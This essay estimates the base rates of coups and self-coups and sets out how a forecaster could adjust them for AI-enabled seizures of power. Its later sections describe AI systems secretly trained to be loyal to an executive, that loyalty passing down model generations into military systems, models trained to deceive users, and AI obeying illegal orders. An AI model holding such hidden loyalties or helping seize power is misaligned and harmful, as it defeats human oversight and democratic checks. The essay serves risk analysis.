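Self-coups usually succeed. In a Milwaukee Independent article, scholars who built the Colpus dataset put the success rate at around 80 percent, and it is 79 percent in Zhu's figures. Ordinary coups succeed only about half the time, probably because their leaders have to win over soldiers and officials whom a president already commands. But that command is not always enough. Goetze and co-authors compared the events of January 2021 with other self-coups and found that military backing for the leader distinguished the successes from the failures.

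Self-coup attempts, like ordinary coup attempts, have been more common in autocracies than in democracies. Autocracies had 74 percent of the self-coup attempts in the Washington Post's figures, and Timoneda reports that nearly three-quarters of ordinary coup attempts took place in dictatorships. If democracies made up about 40 percent of country-years, they had 0.8 self-coup attempts per 100 country-years and autocracies had 1.6.

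The long-run average probably understates the present rate of self-coups. The Colpus scholars counted more self-coups in the decade to 2024 than in any other since the Second World War, while ordinary coups remained far below their peak.

A successful self-coup does not appear in exit data, because the leader stays in office. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress in April 1992 and governed until November 2000, so his only recorded exit is the one in 2000.

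A failed self-coup can lead to the leader's removal. Pedro Castillo tried to dissolve Peru's Congress in December 2022, and Congress removed him the same day. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, lifted it within hours, and lost office after parliament impeached him. Both men left by constitutional procedures, so their exits should count as regular. A forecaster who uses only irregular exits will therefore miss failed self-coups like these, as well as successful ones.

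### A ten-year forecast for a rich, old democracy

Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that someone will seize control of a rich, long-established democracy within ten years. The simplest starting point is the worldwide rate for the three routes together:

- Successful coups, 2020–2025: 1.0 per 100 country-years
- Successful self-coups: 148 attempts × 80 percent ÷ 11,800 country-years ≈ 1.0 per 100
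- Foreign-imposed exits, 1946–2004: 0.15 per 100
- Total: about 2.15 per 100

At that rate, the chance of at least one seizure in ten years is 1 − e^(−0.0215 × 10), or 19 percent. The total is close to Beger and colleagues' rate of 2.0 for irregular changes, but this is a coincidence, because their rate includes revolts and leaves out self-coups.

The choice of period alone can change such a figure substantially. For the question about African coups from the previous section, a forecaster at the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) found an average of 1.65 successful coups a year from 1960 to 2023, which implies an 81 percent chance of at least one in any year. When the period started in 2000 instead, the average fell to about 1.0 and the chance to 65 percent.

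The next step is to leave out dictatorships. If a quarter of the two successful coups a year happen in democracies, and about half of the world's roughly 190 states are democracies, then democracies have 0.5 successful coups per 100 country-years. Successful self-coups add about 0.6, assuming that 80 percent of attempts succeed there too. Foreign removals add almost nothing. The total is a little over 1.1 per 100 country-years, or 11 percent over ten years.

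This rate is still too high for a country such as Canada, because it includes poor and recently founded democracies. *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) found that poverty predicts coups that change the regime but not coups that only replace the leader. A coup in an established democracy would almost always change the regime, so it makes sense to restrict the reference class by income.

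This restriction leaves no events to count. By 2018, no democracy with an income per person above about $26,000 had broken down, over a total that the earlier section estimated at 900 country-years. Established democracies have had irregular exits, but the best known were assassinations after which a lawful successor took over, such as those of Olof Palme of Sweden in 1986 and Yitzhak Rabin of Israel in 1995.

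Zero events don't imply zero risk. Two simple rules turn an empty record into a number.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the yearly risk, p, when no events have been seen. The chance of seeing no events in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5 percent gives a p of about 3 ÷ n. With 900 country-years, the limit is 3 ÷ 900, or 1 in 300 a year, the same rate that was barely compatible with the record in an earlier calculation. Over ten years, the risk at that rate is 3.3 percent.

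**Laplace's rule** gives a single best estimate. It adds one imaginary event and one imaginary year without an event, so after s events in n years the estimated risk for the next year is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With no events in 900 country-years, the formula gives 1 ÷ 902, or 0.11 percent a year. Over ten years, the chance is 1.1 percent, a third of the limit from the rule of three. The formula is based on the assumption that, before anyone looked at the record, every value of the risk from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely. That assumption is implausible for a country like Canada, but 900 country-years of data remove most of its effect on the estimate.

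The United States has gone about 237 years under its constitution without a successful coup or self-coup. From that record alone, Laplace's rule gives a 4 percent chance over ten years, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 12 percent. Narrowing the class to the most relevant country makes the estimate higher than for rich democracies in general, but only because there are fewer years of data, so the imaginary event that Laplace's rule adds has more effect.

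The records of rich democracies are also not independent of one another. If the 900 country-years provide only as much information as 300 independent ones, Laplace's estimate rises to 3.2 percent and the limit to almost 10 percent.

### What do failed attempts add?

Rich democracies have had self-coup attempts, which gives another way to estimate the risk. The Cline Center concluded that some of those involved in the Capitol attack were trying to keep President Trump in office beyond the constitutional limit, and Goetze and co-authors call the event an attempted self-coup. South Korea had a second case in 2024, although its democracy was less than 40 years old.

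Extending the record to 2024 gives two attempts in about 1,100 country-years, or 0.18 per 100. At that rate, a given rich democracy would have a 1.8 percent chance of an attempt within ten years. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.2 to 6 percent, because there are so few cases.

Both attempts failed. If self-coups succeeded as often in rich democracies as elsewhere, the chance of two failures in a row would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. This suggests that they succeed less often in rich democracies, but two cases are too few to be sure. By Laplace's rule, the next attempt would have a 25 percent chance of success, (0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2). The ten-year risk of a successful self-coup would then be about 0.5 percent, close to the 0.4 percent that follows from Treisman's Polity model of democratic breakdown.

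### The chance of at least one seizure among several leading states

A forecaster worried about AI may care less about one country than about whether a seizure happens in any of the states that lead in the technology. If the states have separate risks p₁, p₂ and so on, and these are independent, the chance of at least one seizure is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

The last column below applies this to five states with the same risk.

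| Basis for the estimate | Yearly rate per 100 countries | One state, ten years | At least one of five states, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 2.15 | 19% | 66% |
| Democracies only | 1.15 | 11% | 44% |
| Rich democracies, rule of three (upper limit) | 0.33 | 3.3% | 15% |
| Rich democracies, Laplace's rule | 0.11 | 1.1% | 5% |
| Treisman's Polity model for the United States | 0.04 | 0.4% | 2% |

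The highest estimate is almost 50 times the lowest, and nearly all of the difference comes from which countries are treated as comparable. The rows for rich democracies seem the right starting point for most leading AI states. The worldwide rate mainly reflects countries such as Mali and Burkina Faso.

China is the exception. Its closest historical class is self-coups in autocracies, with 1.6 attempts per 100 country-years and an 80 percent success rate. That implies about a 12 percent chance of a successful self-coup over ten years. By Laplace's rule, replacing one of the five democracies with China raises the chance of at least one seizure from 5 to about 15 percent, and China accounts for most of that total. But the 12 percent is an average over all autocracies, including many with weak ruling parties, and a leader who already faces few checks has less power left to seize.

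It is also doubtful that the risks in different countries are independent. If a new AI capability made a takeover feasible in one country, it might soon do so in others, and leaders could copy one another. Seizures would then tend to happen together, which lowers the chance of at least one if each country's own risk stays the same. If the risks overlapped completely, that chance would be no higher than the risk in the most vulnerable state. Five states with a risk of 1.1 percent each would have between a 1.1 and 5 percent chance of at least one seizure, but a greater chance of several at once than if the risks were independent.

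All these figures describe seizures of power by any means, in a world where AI makes no difference to the risk. The historical frequency of seizures with advanced AI is zero, since nobody has had the technology. Applying Laplace's rule to that zero would be a mistake, because such a seizure was impossible before the technology existed, so those years don't count as trials.

### What have researchers and forecasters published?

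Few people have estimated the probability of an AI-enabled seizure of power, and *AI-Enabled Coups* gives no overall figure. Davidson and colleagues note that coups are rare in mature democracies but argue that advanced AI could change this. The forum post calls the risk comparable in importance to AI takeover, and its readers mostly debated how the two risks affect each other.

In a podcast interview, Filan's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, about the same as his estimate for AI takeover. He considers some of the necessary conditions likely. He thinks a few companies will probably develop the most powerful systems, their chief executives face few effective checks, and the government could take control of the technology if it tried.

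Other steps seem less likely to him. An executive would have to do something egregious, such as secretly making AI systems loyal to himself, and the plan would have to work technically, with that loyalty built into military systems that other people design and inspect. He suggested a chance of about 40 percent for each of two steps, or 16 percent for both, so everything else would need a combined chance of about 60 percent to bring the total to 10 percent. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because either a company or a president could seize power, and those risks add up.

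Davidson's estimate is therefore a chain of judgments rather than a base rate, though he started from the historical record, in which military coups are very rare in mature democracies and takeovers by elected leaders are rare but do happen. He gave no end date, but if the 10 percent covers 20 years, it amounts to about 5 percent per decade, between four and five times the estimate from Laplace's rule. By his judgment, AI would then account for most of the risk.

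He thinks a seizure by the existing ruler is more likely in countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, but he gives no number for them.

The nearest survey result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on answers collected in May and June 2026. The question covered the eight democracies among the ten largest economies: the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada. The median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two of them will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly, meaning that by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

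If all eight countries had the same independent risk, a 25 percent chance of two or more by 2040 would imply a risk of about 12 percent for each. The same assumption gives a 6 percent chance of three or more, close to the experts' 5 percent. Over ten years, the risk for each country would be about 8 percent, seven or eight times the estimate from Laplace's rule.

This comparison is rough. India is much poorer than the other seven and probably carries more of the risk. The experts were forecasting a country's score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, so a slow erosion of democracy would count even if nobody staged a coup or used AI to gain power. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the top ten economies to stay about the same.

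Forecasters on Metaculus were less pessimistic about the United States. In a question listed beside Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021), 55 forecasters put the country's Democracy Index in 2040 at 7.08 out of 10. The index classes a country as authoritarian only at 4 or below. Their central range, 6.26 to 7.68, is well above that, but it does not rule out a small chance of a collapse.

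Three other sources give related figures, but none estimates the chance that a person will use AI to seize a state. Traders in Manifold's *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?* gave Syria 85 percent and Russia 41 percent for a coup of any kind. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, a pilot study on the forum LessWrong, scored countries' resilience from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark, but these scores are not probabilities. *AGI catastrophe and takeover*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, used reference classes, which gave chances from 5 to 60 percent that advanced AI will control the resources humans control today. Those estimates are about AI systems gaining power, not about a president or chief executive using them to take over a state.

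## Could AI make the historical rates misleading?

The historical rates could be too low for a world with advanced AI, because every coup and self-coup so far has depended on people who could have refused to help, and AI might replace them. The rates could also be too high for some kinds of exit, because AI can help rulers find and stop their opponents. The size of either effect is unknown. Forecasters can still start from the historical rates if they state their adjustment for AI as a number that others can check and dispute.

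### The argument that past rates are too low

Davidson and colleagues make the fullest case that AI will raise the risk. Their argument has five steps:

1. Taking or keeping power has always required many people's cooperation. Soldiers use the weapons, officials carry out the orders and workers keep the economy running.
2. Some of these people refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power, which stops some attempts and deters others.
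3. Advanced AI could do their work, with robots and drones in place of soldiers.
4. The AI could be loyal to one person or a small group.
5. Armies and governments may adopt it before they have adequate safeguards.

If all five are right, a check that has kept the rates low will weaken. The rates would probably rise most in established democracies, where soldiers and officials are least willing to help.

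The loyalty in step four could be open or secret. A head of state often formally commands the armed forces and could insist that military AI obey the commander. If developers train a system to follow both the law and the head of state, with no rule for when the two conflict, it may carry out illegal orders. Secret loyalty could start inside an AI company that has replaced its engineers with AI. The chief executive could order those systems to make the next generation loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached the army's systems. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, researchers had already trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to detect.

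Arms manufacturers have long produced enough weapons to overthrow a government, but Davidson told Filan that he knew of none that had tried. He attributes this to the need for soldiers, whom the state trains, and the need for several suppliers to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a company whose AI designed most of an army's weapons would not need partners.

AI could also raise the risk even without robot soldiers. Mass job losses could cause the kind of turmoil that often precedes coups. A government that taxed a few AI companies instead of millions of workers would have less reason to keep its citizens content, as happens in some oil states. Cheap AI labour would also let a president prosecute opponents under laws that the state has never had enough staff to enforce.

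### Do coups need many people?

Only the first two steps are claims about the past, and research on coups only partly supports them. Some successful coups have involved very few soldiers. Davidson and colleagues cite Ghana in 1981, where ten soldiers carried out the coup, and Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, where 60 troops deposed the president. They also cite Gabon, where about 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba in 1964 (they date it to 1963). But French troops restored him within days, so the coup would not count as successful under Powell and Thyne's seven-day test.

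The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains how so few can win. His book *Seizing Power* (2014) treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what everyone else is doing. Officers rarely want to fight their own army, so they try to join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore need to convince the rest of the army that the coup has already succeeded.

Singh studied coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000. He also spent hundreds of hours interviewing people about seven attempts in Ghana, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Most of the officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. In one tactic he describes, a plotter calls the senior commanders together and announces that they have all agreed to a coup. If nobody objects, each commander has reason to believe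 that the others have agreed.

*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) goes further, with a mathematical model of coups in which only arms, command and closeness to the ruler matter and extra people add nothing.

The claim that plotters need many helpers is therefore too strong, at least for coups, which need only a few active helpers as long as almost everyone else stays out of the way. Davidson accepts this, and told Filan that a coup could succeed if 10 percent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This weakens the argument about replacing soldiers with AI, since a shortage of helpers can't be the main reason that coups are rare. It also means that training military AI to stay out of politics would not be enough to prevent a coup, because plotters benefit when others don't intervene.

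AI might make a bigger difference to what soldiers believe about one another. At present, a false claim that the whole army supports a coup has to spread through thousands of separate conversations, and some officers will doubt it. A hacked AI adviser, as in the scenario described earlier, could give every officer the same false report at once.

### Do soldiers' convictions matter?

If Singh is right that convictions matter little during a coup, replacing principled soldiers with obedient machines would remove only a little protection. His critics think that convictions matter more. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, points out that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and that his data begin only in 1950. Orbach describes two earlier coups that failed largely because of what soldiers believed:

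- **Germany, July 1944:** Officers plotting against Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them. Once it was clear that Hitler had survived their bomb, nobody found this credible, because both sides assumed that soldiers would not turn on him while he lived.
- **Japan, February 1936:** More than a thousand soldiers occupied central Tokyo, and some undecided officers considered joining them. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt. Most officers regarded him as divine, so even sympathetic generals abandoned the rebels.

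The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz finds another example in *Seizing Power*'s own case studies. In her Strategy Bridge review, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, she notes that plotters in Ghana in 1967 had seized control of the message, but their coup collapsed when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them.

These cases suggest that Singh and his critics are each partly right. Soldiers may follow whoever they expect to win, but their shared convictions help determine who that is. American officers expect one another to obey the constitution, so a general who planned a coup would expect to act alone. Machines that obeyed whoever commanded them would remove that expectation. The criticisms of Singh therefore strengthen the argument about AI, particularly for established democracies.

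### Why self-coups may be the greater risk

The argument that AI could replace people whose cooperation is needed to seize power fits self-coups better than ordinary coups. An ordinary coup can be over in a day, but a president who dismantles a democracy needs help for years from prosecutors, election officials, police and tax inspectors. Any of them can delay, leak or resign. AI systems that did these people's jobs without objecting would remove many of these obstacles.

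Holding power after a coup also takes more people than seizing it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that had to return power to civilians because so much of society had stopped cooperating. If AI and robots could have replaced strikers, the junta might have stayed in power.

AI that followed the existing chain of command would most help the people at the top of it, who already have the best chance of carrying out a successful coup. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) sorts 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 by the plotters' position. Officers outside the political elite led 286, and senior insiders led the other 191. The insiders were much more likely to succeed.

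However, anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it. A ruler who knew that an AI system was unreliable would be foolish to give it an army, and a system that only seemed reliable might later displace the ruler. A reader of Davidson and colleagues' forum post points out that the ruler would have few people left to keep the system under control. This danger could deter cautious plotters, but coups already attract people who are willing to risk execution.

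### AI as protection for incumbents

AI could also make irregular exits rarer. According to LSE, full autocracies can resist coups partly because their surveillance stops potential plotters from coordinating. If AI makes surveillance cheaper and more accurate, more rulers could gain this protection.

The best evidence comes from China, though it concerns protests. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether autocracy and AI strengthen each other. They combined data on local unrest with records of government purchases from AI companies. ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control* gives the size of the data: 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020, and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found effects in both directions:

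- After local unrest, police agencies bought more facial-recognition AI.
- Where they had bought more of it, there was less unrest later.

SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a research brief from Stanford University, reports that the purchases also led the industry to innovate more for both government and commercial customers. An autocracy that buys AI to control protest may therefore improve the AI it can buy later.

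The study measured unrest with a database compiled from news reports. If censorship became stricter where police bought cameras, reported unrest could have fallen more than actual unrest. China also had no irregular change of leader in those years, so the results can't show whether facial recognition keeps rulers in power.

Even if AI surveillance prevents protest, it would have only a small effect on the total number of irregular exits by that route. Popular protest accounts for 31 of the 451 removals by domestic actors from 1919 to 2004, so halving those would lower the total by about 3 percent. Soldiers and officials account for 334. If surveillance of the army and the government halved those, the total would fall by 37 percent. Direct evidence on whether AI surveillance prevents coups seems to be scarce, so the larger effect is a guess.

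Capozza's model gives one reason to expect some effect, because it implies that indiscriminate terror topples regimes while selective terror protects them. AI surveillance makes repression more selective by helping the police find a few organisers in a large crowd or a few disloyal officers in a large army. A ruler could then remove them without frightening everyone else into revolt.

AI might also reduce the threat that dictators have long faced from their own security forces. Any force strong enough to protect dictators can also depose them. A security chief who runs the surveillance system, for example, can turn it against the ruler. An AI system under the ruler's direct control would remove that threat, but it would make whoever built the system more dangerous.

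AI could reduce irregular exits while increasing seizures of power. The previous section put successful coups and successful self-coups at about 1.0 each per 100 country-years. If AI halved the rate of coups and doubled the rate of self-coups, seizures of power would rise from 2.0 to 2.5 per 100 country-years, but exit data would show only the fall in coups.

### Radio, aircraft and social media

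Earlier technologies also changed how leaders fall, and it was hard to predict whom they would help. Radio let plotters reach the whole army at once, so the broadcasting station became a standard target, though it later lost much of its value. The strategist Edward Luttwak writes in the revised edition of his coup handbook, *Coup d’État*, that even very small countries may now have a dozen broadcasters, and that social media has made broadcasting itself less important. But he thinks that the essence of a coup had not changed by 2015.

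Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 shows how far the advantage had shifted. Soldiers took over the state broadcaster, a private news channel and a newspaper, but President Erdoğan still reached the public through a video call on a mobile phone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Plotters still use television, however. The column *Coup contagion?* describes armed men in uniform announcing a coup on Benin's state television in December 2025, a day before the government regained full control.

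Aircraft have had mixed effects too. In the early 1930s, Japanese officers planned to kill their country's political leaders with naval bombers and poison gas, but gave up when senior generals turned against them. In Gabon in 1964, aircraft helped the president, because French troops could fly in before the plotters had secured the country.

These examples support keeping the historical rate as the starting point. Each technology helped both governments and plotters, and both adapted to it. Radio, television and jet aircraft all spread before 1990, yet the estimated rate of irregular exits stayed between 4.6 and 6.5 per 100 country-years. The largest change, the fall to 1.8 after 1990, coincided with the end of the Cold War and has mainly political explanations.

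The comparison has a serious weakness, because radios and aircraft still needed people to operate them, and those people could refuse orders. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but they called off an attack on the parliament because they were almost certain that their troops would not obey. AI that replaced the troops would remove that obstacle, which no earlier technology has done. Institutions may also have less time to adapt to AI than they had with radio.

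The exit data aren't enough to determine how much any technology mattered. They show when the overall rate changed, but not what equipment the plotters or the government used. New technologies also reached many countries at about the same time as other changes, so there is no clear comparison group.

Success rates are not much help either. Capozza argues that the success rate stays near one-half because plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of execution. If so, a technology that favoured plotters would lead to more attempts and might leave the success rate unchanged. The record fits this argument only roughly, since about two-thirds of attempts succeeded from 2003 to 2010.

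Any effect of AI will also be slow to show up in exit data. At two successful coups a year, the expected number in a decade is 20, but chance alone would often produce anything from 12 to 29, so a rise of a quarter, to 25, could not be distinguished from luck. An effect would be much harder to detect in rich democracies. If there are 30 of them and each has the 0.11 percent yearly risk from Laplace's rule, the expected number of seizures in a decade is 0.33. Even if AI tripled the risk, there would be a 37 percent chance of seeing none.

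### Adjusting the base rate with a stated multiplier

A forecaster who thinks that AI changes the risk can multiply the base rate by a number, m. The chance of at least one seizure of power over T years is then

1 − e^(−r × m × T)

where r is the yearly base rate. If m is 1, AI makes no difference. If m is below 1, AI makes seizures rarer.

Past changes in these rates give some idea of what size of multiplier is plausible. The rate of irregular exits was 3.6 times as high in its highest period as in its lowest. Successful coups varied more, falling by a factor of 20 from about 10 per 100 countries a year at their peak in the 1960s to about 0.5 in the 2010s. That comparison uses the two extremes, however. The published forecasts in the previous section imply multipliers of about 4 to 8 for rich democracies, if we assume Davidson's estimate covers 20 years and count the survey's slow democratic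 erosion as a seizure of power.

Nobody knows the right value, so it is better to use several and give each a weight. The example below uses invented weights for one rich, old democracy over ten years, with a base rate of 0.11 percent a year.

| Multiplier | What it assumes | Weight | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | AI mostly helps to expose plots | 30% | 0.5% |
| 2 | AI helps plotters somewhat, and most safeguards hold | 50% | 2.2% |
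| 10 | AI can replace most of the people a plotter would need | 20% | 10.4% |
| Weighted average | | | 3.3% |

More than 60 percent of the average comes from the bottom case, although it has the smallest weight. Forecasters who disagree about the total should therefore first compare how likely they think a very large multiplier is. They may also disagree about when the multiplier would rise. If it were 1 for five years and 10 for the next five, the ten-year chance would be about 6 percent, compared with 10 percent if it were 10 throughout.

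The forecaster should also say in advance which developments would change the weights. The table lists several based on the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose, and the last row adds one based on coups themselves.

| What to watch | Would raise the multiplier | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Command of autonomous weapons | One person can direct enough of them to stage a coup | Orders to large groups need several officials' approval |
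| Military suppliers | One company's AI designs most systems | Several independent companies' AI does |
| Access to the strongest AI | A few executives or officials have it | Legislators from several parties and outside auditors have it too |
| Checks for secret loyalties | Auditors see only the finished system | Auditors also see the training data and code |
| Attempts to seize power | Plotters succeed with AI in place of human helpers | AI systems refuse illegal orders and the attempt fails |

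Suppose the army in the example adopts autonomous weapons that obey the head of state without any independent legal check. The forecaster had previously judged this 10 percent likely if the true multiplier was 0.5, 20 percent if it was 2, and 60 percent if it was 10. Multiplying each weight by the matching likelihood gives 3, 10 and 12 percent. Rescaling these to total 100 gives new weights of 12, 40 and 48 percent, and the ten-year forecast rises from 3.3 to 5.9 percent.

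If AI makes coups rarer and self-coups more common, the forecaster should give each its own base rate and multiplier, then add the adjusted rates, because a single multiplier cannot represent both changes. The base rates should come from years before AI could have affected them. Otherwise, the forecaster will count AI's effect twice, once in the base rate and again in the multiplier.
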